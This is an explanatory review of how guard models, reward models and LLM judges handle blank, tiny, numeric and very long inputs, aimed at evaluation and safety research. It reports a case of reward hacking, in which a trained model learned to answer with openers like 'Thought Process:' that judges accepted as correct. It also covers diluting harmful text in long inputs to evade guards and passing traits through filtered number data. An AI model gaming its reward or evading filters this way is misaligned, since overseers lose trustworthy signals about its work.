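# How safety classifiers and reward models behave on very short, very long and malformed inputs

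## What do these classifiers compute, and which inputs count as extreme?

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots often use one to check what the user typed and another to check the language model's answer before the user sees it. A reward model scores how good a response is, and developers use the scores during training to steer a language model towards responses that people prefer. Both are usually language models themselves, adapted to output a verdict or a number.

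Developers build and test these systems mostly on ordinary passages, such as a question of a dozen words or an answer of a few paragraphs. In real use, people also send an empty message by accident, type "40", or paste in a whole contract. Some systems check an answer while it is still half written, and attackers bury a request under pages of filler. The classifier normally returns a verdict for these inputs too, in the same format as its verdicts on ordinary passages.

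Safety classifiers have many names, including guardrail, safeguard and moderation model. Below, "guard model" means any model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe.

### From text to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An English word takes a little more than one token on average. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Each token's list is called its hidden state, or activation. Most of these classifiers compute their output from the last token's hidden state, because it can include information from every token before it.

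The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier for spotting attacks in prompts, has a window of 512 tokens, according to ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025). Meta's Llama Guard 2 has a window of 8,192 tokens, which must hold its instructions as well as the text. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of defences against attacks on chatbots, cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long. This kept the instructions at both ends intact, but a harmful sentence in the middle would never have reached the classifier.

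### How a guard model reaches a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that many later guard models follow. The software inserts the conversation into a fixed template, which lists the categories of forbidden content, states whether to judge the user or the assistant, and prescribes the output: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, then any violated categories. When a message is empty, the model still receives the rest of the template, with a gap where the message should be.

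At the last position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, as a candidate for the next word. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard, so one step is enough. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, a study of guard models on long texts, express the verdict as a margin:

$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A positive margin means "unsafe". If we count only these two words, the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which gives 0.5 for a margin of 0 and about 0.88 for a margin of 2. There is no third word for "nothing here to judge", and every input gets a margin, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

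Guard models differ in which labels they assign and when they assign them. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. It also describes a streaming version that labels each token of a response as the language model generates it. The streaming guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies a small output layer at every token, with a default threshold of 0.5 for labeling the text so far unsafe. The models in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) generate written reasoning about a policy supplied by the operator before they label the content.

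A guard that writes text can also fail to produce a readable verdict, which is called a parse failure. Researchers disagree on how to count these failures. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) searches the output for the word "unsafe" and counts everything else as safe. Chen and colleagues count an unreadable output as the opposite of the correct label, so garbled output on a harmless text is an error under their method but a success under the first.

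### Reward models, judges and probes

To make a standard reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts words, and attach a layer that turns the last hidden state into one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives in this form:

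$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a score gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the dataset, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of −2 for an empty response means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the usual recipe applies the training loss only at the final token, normally an end-of-text marker, and discards the outputs at all other positions. Scoring half a response therefore uses an output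 that the loss never directly trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes two other designs that do produce scores along the way. Outcome reward models estimate at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade, so it needs no special output layer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs YES if the response agrees with the reference and NO if it doesn't. The model in training gets a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Other judges compare two responses and pick the better one.

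An activation probe classifies text using a hidden state $h$ from inside a language model, rather than the model's text output. In the simplest case, it computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. If that model is processing the text anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Safe Transformer* (2026) uses a similar method. It froze a small Llama model and trained an encoder on the model's activations with 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts. It tested two ways of reading a prompt, from the end token or from an average over tokens. The choice could matter for long texts, because in a plain average, ten harmful tokens carry a tenth of the weight in a 100-token prompt and a thousandth in a 10,000-token one.

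### How to count the errors

Suppose a guard model checks 100 unsafe and 900 safe inputs, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe inputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Unsafe recall* is the share of truly unsafe inputs that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. A *false alarm* is a safe input that the guard flags. There are 45, a rate of 5% of the safe inputs. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 64%. *F1* combines precision and recall in one number,

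$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most inputs are safe. This guard scores 93.5%, but one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of inputs. With 9,900 safe inputs and the same 5% false alarm rate, the guard would raise 495 false alarms and its precision would drop to about 14%, even though it would behave the same on any single input. A test set without safe inputs cannot reveal false alarms. Chen and colleagues list the public sets SimpleSafetyTests, StrongReject and S-Eval as entirely unsafe.

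*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so a guard can have a high AUROC and still miss many unsafe inputs because its threshold is too high. Of the 90,000 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe input, the guard flagged only the unsafe input in 68,400 (80 × 855) and only the safe one in 900 (20 × 45). The table does not show which input scored higher in the remaining pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

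A *false acceptance* occurs when a judge or reward model accepts a worthless response as good. If a judge answers YES to 50 of 1,000 blank responses, its false acceptance rate on blanks is 5%.

The literature uses "false positive" for two opposite errors. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on an open guard model, it means a harmless prompt that the guard blocks. Zhao and colleagues use it for an empty or meaningless answer that the judge rewards. A low false positive rate therefore means that a guard is rarely too strict, or that a judge is rarely too lenient.

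### Which inputs count as extreme

| Kind of input | Harmless example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or blank | a message that consists of one space | no content to judge |
| One token | "Thursday" | a topic at most, no request or claim |
| Punctuation | ":" | no meaning outside a sentence |
| Digits alone | "40" | the meaning depends on the question |
| Fragment | "To reset the router, first hold down the" | the rest could change the verdict |
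| Very long | a complete novel with a request for a summary | the text may exceed the window or the lengths in training |
| Long with a small harmful part | thirty pages of meeting minutes with one insult in the middle | the evidence is a tiny share of the text |

Inputs with little or no content, such as blanks, punctuation, bare digits and stray tokens, are called *degenerate inputs*. A *fragment* is any piece of a longer text. A *prefix* is a fragment made up of the first part of an unfinished response, and streaming guards routinely receive prefixes as input.

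The meeting minutes are an example of *dilution*, in which the harmful share of an input shrinks as harmless text is added. A 20-word insult makes up about 8% of a 256-word text and about 0.06% of a 32,768-word one. Chen and colleagues, whose shortest and longest test settings are these two lengths, find that unsafe recall falls as length increases.

It makes more sense to define extreme inputs relative to the texts a particular classifier was trained on than by a fixed word count. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a family of small safety and privacy classifiers, has a maximum of 384 tokens, while the training data for *AprielGuard* allow for sequences of up to 32,000. A five-page letter far exceeds the first limit but fits well within the second.

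### Inputs without a correct label

An input is *mislabelled* if it has a correct label and the classifier outputs the other one. For example, a blank prompt contains no request, so it is safe under any policy that defines harm by content, and a guard that flags it has mislabelled it. A blank answer to an arithmetic problem is wrong, so a judge that accepts it has also mislabelled it.

A classifier might receive the response "40" without the question. The response is correct and harmless if someone asked for eight times five, but it may be dangerous if someone asked how many tablets of a medicine make a fatal dose. Without the question, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is the correct label, so the input is *unlabelable*. The same response is an ordinary case for a guard that also receives the question.

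Many prefixes also lack a definite label, because the rest of the response could make it safe or unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) treats the safety of a response as inherently uncertain early in generation and replaces the label with a probability. It estimates how likely the unfinished response is to turn unsafe by sampling continuations. If 30 of 100 continuations turn unsafe, the target is 0.3, which neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" label can express. A prefix doesn't need a probability if its label is already settled, as when the first sentence is a threat.

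Missing context is different from a policy dispute, in which people can read the full exchange and still disagree about where to draw the line. The "controversial" label in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers both context-dependent harm and policy disputes. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 apparent failures of its guard and sorts them into genuine errors, mistakes in the benchmark's labels, and cases that remain ambiguous under its own rules. An input like "40" would presumably fall in the last group. A test that marks verdicts on such inputs right or wrong mostly measures agreement with the labeler's assumptions.

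### Why training data are thin at the extremes

Ordinary data cleaning is part of the reason. Inan and colleagues trained and tested the first Llama Guard on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. They took the first human message from each conversation in an existing collection, generated new responses, and discarded badly formatted examples. They trained the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

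*HaloGuard 1.0* has a far larger dataset, about 1.26 million prompts, but a maximum input length of only 1,200 tokens. Its filters "drop empty, malformed, or low-information prompts", and a later pass over the translated data removes short outputs such as "None" and "N/A". This filtering is sensible, because a blank record usually means that something broke in the pipeline, but it also removes the examples from which a guard could learn that a blank is safe. The developers did adjust the mix of lengths to keep terse, fragmentary prompts, and they added prompts with altered spacing, punctuation and encodings. The dataset therefore covers some short and odd inputs, and the gap is worst for inputs with no content at all.

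*Predict, Don't React* reports a longer limit of 8,192 tokens, and *AprielGuard* reports the 32,000 already mentioned. But a maximum doesn't show how many examples come near it, and OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives no length range for the model's training data.

Test sets do little to expose the gap. In the figures Chen and colleagues compiled, prompts average 8.4 words in XSTest and 11.4 in SimpleSafetyTests, two common safety benchmarks. Even S-Eval, which has the longest prompts in their needle pool, averages 182 words, and responses in WildGuardTest average 272. The 5,717 Kazakh prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) range from 1 to 16 words, with a mean of 6. Averages can hide a few very long items, but all these figures are far below the tens of thousands of words in a pasted book.

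For reward models, training data on extreme inputs is probably sparse for a different reason. Their training pairs typically consist of language models' real attempts to answer, which are rarely as short as a single colon. Few comparisons would then show that a colon is worse than a mediocre paragraph, so the reward model would have to score a colon by extrapolating from real answers.

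## What do guard models do with single sentences, single words, numbers and empty inputs?

Researchers have tested classifiers on single sentences far more often than on anything shorter. The most detailed figures come from general language models prompted to act as classifiers, not from dedicated guard models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three fairly small open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model first judged sentences one at a time, then had to find harmful sentences inside prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens.

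### Sentences judged alone

The sentences came from three public datasets: IHC (hate speech), OffensEval (offensive language) and JigsawToxic (toxic comments). They were mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments of about 30 tokens each. The prompt included a definition of the type of harm, four worked examples, and instructions to answer yes or no, and to answer no if unsure.

| Dataset (share truly harmful) | Model | Share flagged | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
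|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC (38%) | Llama | 71% | 89% | 48% | 60% |
| | Qwen | 46% | 71% | 59% | 31% |
| | Mistral | 70% | 90% | 49% | 58% |
| OffensEval (33%) | Llama | 69% | 89% | 43% | 58% |
| | Qwen | 47% | 77% | 55% | 32% |
| | Mistral | 59% | 84% | 48% | 46% |
| JigsawToxic (11%) | Llama | 37% | 98% | 28% | 30% |
| | Qwen | 22% | 94% | 47% | 13% |
| | Mistral | 37% | 97% | 29% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the others. On IHC, for example, Llama flagged 71.1% of all sentences, and 52.2% of those were harmless, so wrongly flagged sentences made up 37.1% of the dataset. Harmless sentences made up 61.9% of the dataset, so the false alarm rate was 60% (37.1 / 61.9).

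Llama and Mistral therefore flagged most of the harmless sentences in the hate speech data, despite the instruction to answer no when unsure. Precision was lowest on JigsawToxic, mainly because toxic comments are rare there. That dataset had the lowest false alarm rates of the three, and with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, Llama's precision rose from 28% to 76%.

Recall was also higher when a sentence expressed the harm openly. On the balanced version of OffensEval, Qwen caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59% of those that implied the offence. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much of the over-flagging a stricter threshold would fix.

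### The same kind of sentence in a long list

For the long prompts, Ghorbanpour and Fraser drew harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. They varied the length (600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens) and the harmful share (5%, 10%, 25% or 50%), with 128 prompts for each setting. Qwen and Mistral, which have larger context windows than Llama, also received prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens and showed the same patterns.

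When the models judged sentences in a list, their recall was lower than for sentences judged alone, but the share of sentences they flagged was much closer to the true share of harmful ones. For example, if 25 of 100 sentences are harmful and a model flags 25, of which 15 are harmful, its count is exactly right but its recall is only 60%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives the model a better idea of how many harmful sentences to expect, but not enough evidence about which ones they are.

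For Llama on IHC and OffensEval, the list produced slightly better macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences) than judging sentences alone when only 5% or 10% of sentences were harmful. When 25% or more were harmful, judging sentences alone did better. Within the lists, precision and recall for harmful sentences both rose with the share of harmful sentences, but macro-F1 stopped improving at around 25% because the models began to mislabel more of the harmless sentences.

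In 1,500-token prompts with 25% harmful content, the models did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral was a partial exception, since it did slightly better on two of the three datasets when they were in the middle than at the beginning.

The single-sentence and list tests differ in more than length. A yes-or-no question requires the model to judge each sentence, whereas a model that writes a list of harmful sentences can leave some out. Longer inputs also contain more harmful sentences to find. At about 30 tokens per sentence, with 25% of sentences harmful, a 600-token prompt has roughly 5 and a 6,000-token prompt has roughly 50.

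A separate experiment addressed this second problem by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Both recall and precision fell. This is good evidence of dilution in prompted general models, at least for random lists of unconnected sentences. Chen and colleagues ran the corresponding long-input tests on dedicated guard models.

### Short texts with a loaded word

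Toxicity classifiers gave false alarms on short harmless sentences before guard models existed. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man." Slides from a talk at the Data Council conference list a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

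The cause was the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment with the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. A classifier can reduce its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity, and a five-word sentence has few other words to outweigh it. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter than harmless ones, so a classifier sensitive to length could treat shortness as further evidence.

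Dixon and colleagues tried to fix both problems by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They added enough at each length to match the ratio of toxic to harmless examples in the rest of the dataset. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made from templates, and measured the gap between the false alarm rate for sentences containing each identity word and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. AUROC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. The researchers found that balancing by length was "especially important", but they didn't test a version without it, so we don't know how much it contributed to the improvement.

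Another study from 2018 concerns inputs that have lost nearly all their meaning. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs one word at a time. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction $y$ when that word is removed:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

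Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without the word. They kept deleting words of low importance, one at a time, as long as the prediction stayed the same.

When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words for questions about a paragraph, 2.3 for questions about an image, and 1.5 for a task on whether one sentence follows from another. People could no longer do the tasks reliably with these inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions, for example, fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

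Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a model to assign low confidence to meaningless inputs. The same could well apply to a guard model, which must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" for every input. But none of the tested models was a safety classifier, and only the question was shortened, so the models still had the full paragraph or image to use. The method also searches for inputs on which confidence stays high, so it cannot show how often an ordinary one-word message gets a confident verdict.

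The proposed remedy was further training that rewarded correct answers on normal inputs and maximum uncertainty on the shortened ones. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its earlier level, and the shortened questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. The gains on the other two tasks were smaller. For a guard with two labels, maximum uncertainty means a probability of 0.5, which is a common threshold for flagging. The extra uncertainty would help only if the surrounding software had a third option, such as asking the user for more text.

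### Recent guards on short prompts

Recent guard models still make the kind of errors Dixon and colleagues described. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its small guard model (0.3 billion parameters) flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, although the benchmarks label both as safe. The paper attributes such errors to sensitivity to individual words and a lack of context.

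Some of the apparent errors came from the benchmark labels. Aegis 2.0, a collection of labelled conversations, labels fragments such as "Yes, that is the one." as "unsafe" because its annotators saw the complete conversation. The guard received only the fragment and classified it as safe. The developers think these fragments can't be classified without the surrounding conversation. They picked their examples by hand, so there is no error rate for short fragments as a group.

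*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of attacks on chatbots. Granite, an IBM guard, raised false alarms on 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The percentages imply about 113 prompts in each group, so its false alarms rose from 2 to 12. Qwen3Guard's rose from none to 4, and ShieldGemma, a Google guard, had none in any group.

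Short prompts don't by themselves cause many false alarms. Mozilla.ai's documentation for any-guardrail, a library that runs many guard models through one interface, reports false alarm rates on XSTest, whose prompts are very short, and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic. *WildGuard*, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI, had a rate of 1.2% on XSTest and 79% on OR-Bench. The rates for *PolyGuard*, a multilingual guard, were 1.6% and 73%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety* had high rates on both sets, at 26% and 67%.

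*Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for language models, found similar rates on the thousand hardest OR-Bench prompts. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% and 82.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The report's own guards flagged only 7.2% and 14.9%. The wording of a short prompt seems to matter more than its length, although none of these tests has separate results for one-word inputs.

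### Numbers

A number can have a harmful meaning even though it contains no harmful words for a guard model to react to. For example, white supremacists write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but 88 is also the number of keys on a piano.

Linguists call such coded expressions dog whistles. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 300 of them and found that harmful content escapes toxicity detectors when it contains them. Banning the terms is a poor solution because people also use them innocently, as *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) points out. A guard needs the surrounding text to tell the two uses apart, and a message that consists only of "88" has none.

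When a guard receives a question and a bare number as the answer, a verdict on the whole exchange may reflect only the question. The three guards in Mozilla.ai's documentation classify the request and the response separately, and the library rejects the exchange if either is flagged as harmful. If someone asks how much of a drug is fatal and the assistant answers with a number, the rejection doesn't show whether the guard flagged the number. To find out, an operator has to check the separate result for the response.

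Number sequences can also transmit a trait from one language model to another. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what remains. The student then names that animal as its favourite more often than it did before training.

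van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. Their filter for number data checked only the format, such as whether the output was numeric and had the right number of items. A filter that looked for harmful meaning would have had nothing to find in "412, 533, 654". Even a classifier trained specifically to distinguish the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones reached an AUROC of just 0.53, barely better than guessing. The researchers expected that fewer digits would leave less room for a hidden signal, but the effect became stronger as they went from three-digit numbers to single digits.

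Filters can do better when the data consist of words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used lists of names from a teacher model with a preference for lions. An LLM judge removed every "lionel", which had made up 7.9% of the names. It also removed every "lucian" and "lyle", which have no obvious connection to lions.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, one of three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation.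 One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from training and in 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with 9% before training.

*The Balloon Effect* (2026) is evidence against the LoRA explanation, because it trained all the weights of its student models and still concluded that traits get through whichever channel a filter leaves open. It measured transfer as the difference between two students' preferences for particular animal names. This measure may detect shifts too small to change the answers a model gives.

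This dispute matters less for guard models than it may seem. A guard is right to label "412, 533, 654" as safe, because the sequence cannot harm anyone who reads it, but that label does not prove that the data are safe for training another model.

### Empty inputs

There is documentation on empty inputs but little data. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no tests of guard models on empty, blank, punctuation-only or digits-only input, so their error rates on such inputs are unknown. Researchers have studied LLM judges more, and Zhao and colleagues measured how often these judges accept blank responses.

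Mozilla.ai's documentation describes how two guards handle a missing response. The template for *PolyGuard* always has a place for both the request and the response. If the calling program supplies no response, the library inserts an empty one, so the guard still receives questions about a response that doesn't exist. *WildGuard* judges only the request in that case, and its output may contain no verdict on a response.

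If the library cannot read a verdict from any of the three guards, it "fails closed", which means that it treats the exchange as unsafe. With *WildGuard* and *Nemotron Content Safety*, the library does this if the verdict is missing for either the request or a response that the guard was supposed to judge. With *PolyGuard*, it does this only if both verdicts are unreadable. As documented, a response could therefore pass *PolyGuard* without a readable verdict if the guard called the request harmless.

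Failing closed protects against harmful text that makes the guard produce garbled output, but it would also block an accidental blank message that had the same effect. The library marks these cases as parse failures, so an operator can tell them apart from real "unsafe" verdicts and ask the user to try again. Counting all rejections together will overstate how often the guard found something harmful.

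According to Google's documentation for Perspective, its toxicity scoring service, the server returns an error if the caller names no language and automatic detection fails. A row of digits or spaces contains very little that a language detector can use, but the documentation doesn't specify what happens to such inputs. An error leaves the text without a score, so the calling program has to decide whether to let it through.

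## Why do judges and reward models give credit to empty or one-token responses?

Research on how LLM judges handle blank responses began with a training run that went wrong. Zhao and colleagues were training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and the small model earned a reward for each YES.

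### How the training run collapsed

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model's outputs drifted far from those of the original model. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

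This kind of training makes a response more likely if it earns more than the average reward. Suppose real attempts are right half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average. An opener that the judge accepts nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on average, however hard the question is. Because many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase, the model only had to stop after the first line.

### Ten responses without an answer

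Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, which they called "master keys", on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

The questions came from five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic, MATH has high-school problems, and AIME has olympiad-level ones. The general-purpose judges had explicit instructions to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so every YES also violated their prompt.

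| Judge | Blank space, Multi-subject | Blank space, MATH | "Solution", MATH | Average, all responses and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 92.4% | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 70.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 29.0% | 35.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 23.8% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 57.7% | 32.2% | 12.4% |
| General-Verifier | 26.7% | 66.8% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
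| GPT-o1 | 0.3% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 6.0% |

These false acceptance rates differ widely between judges, and also between benchmarks for the same judge. Claude 4 accepted no blank responses on the Multi-subject questions but more than half of them on MATH, so a test on the first benchmark alone would have missed this failure.

Trivial changes to the response also affected how often it was accepted. GPT-4o accepted a blank space for 35.9% of GSM8K problems, a period for 12.3% and a comma for 0.3%. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME problems and "Solution" for 0.1%.

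Models that graded ordinary answers well still gave credit to empty or one-token responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on real responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. LLaMA3-70B was right on 92.5% of VerifyBench, a public test of answer-checking, but had the worst average in the table.

### Is the judge solving the problem itself?

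Larger judges did not reliably have lower false acceptance rates. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest rate, but it agreed too little with human graders (kappa of 0.10) to be useful as a judge. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the rise among the largest models occurs because a large model may solve the problem itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. When the two match, it outputs YES, whatever the response contains. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

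They tested two changes that bear on this idea. The first removed the question from the judge's prompt, which leaves nothing to solve. The second had the judge reason step by step before its verdict, with a majority vote over five attempts. The table gives average false acceptance rates over the ten responses.

| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
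|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Removing the question nearly eliminated the problem in mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. The results with reasoning also fit the hypothesis, though the researchers don't discuss this. The judges accepted empty answers most often on problems they could probably have solved themselves. With reasoning, the 7B judge's rate jumped to 88% on grade-school arithmetic but stayed at 4% on olympiad problems. LLaMA3-8B showed the same pattern, averaging about 78% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH and 8% on AIME.

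But self-solving can't be the only cause. Without the reasoning step, LLaMA3-8B accepted 92% of blank responses on AIME, and a model that small could not have solved that many olympiad problems. The 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve. Claude 4's results also fit this explanation poorly, since it accepted far fewer blank responses on GSM8K (14.8%) than on the harder MATH problems.

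A general tendency to answer YES may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic answer-checking, reports that one LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Not every model shows this tendency: in another study in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

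The two changes are of limited use as remedies. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question for mathematics tasks, where a judge can usually compare the final answer directly with the reference. They advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. They don't report how accurately judges grade real answers with the shortened prompt, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

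Combining reasoning with a vote helped one judge and hurt another. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it lowered the 72B judge's rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The two techniques were never tested separately, so we can't tell which one caused the increase. Voting works best when voters make independent mistakes, and five samples from one model are unlikely to. Even a panel of different models may not help much. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so heavily that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

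### Retraining the judge on first sentences

The most effective fix was adding training data. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 responses, each labelled as matching or not matching a reference answer. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical example states only that we need to find the mode, median and average of some donations.

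The Master-RM judges are versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B trained on the original data plus 20,000 fragments, all labelled NO. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added fragments. The judges' false acceptance rates averaged 0.1% (7B) and 0.8% (32B), and their highest rates for any pairing of response and benchmark were 2.9% and 5.4%.

The added fragments account for less of the improvement than these numbers suggest. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge, was trained from the same 7B base model on the original 160,000 examples, without the fragments. It already accepted the ten test responses only 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model, so ordinary training on the judging task removed most of the problem. The fragments mainly helped with what was left, such as "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning, where the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.0%.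 Oddly, the labels for the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted the test responses two times in three on average. Presumably training on its labels still worked because the training responses were real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B grades well.

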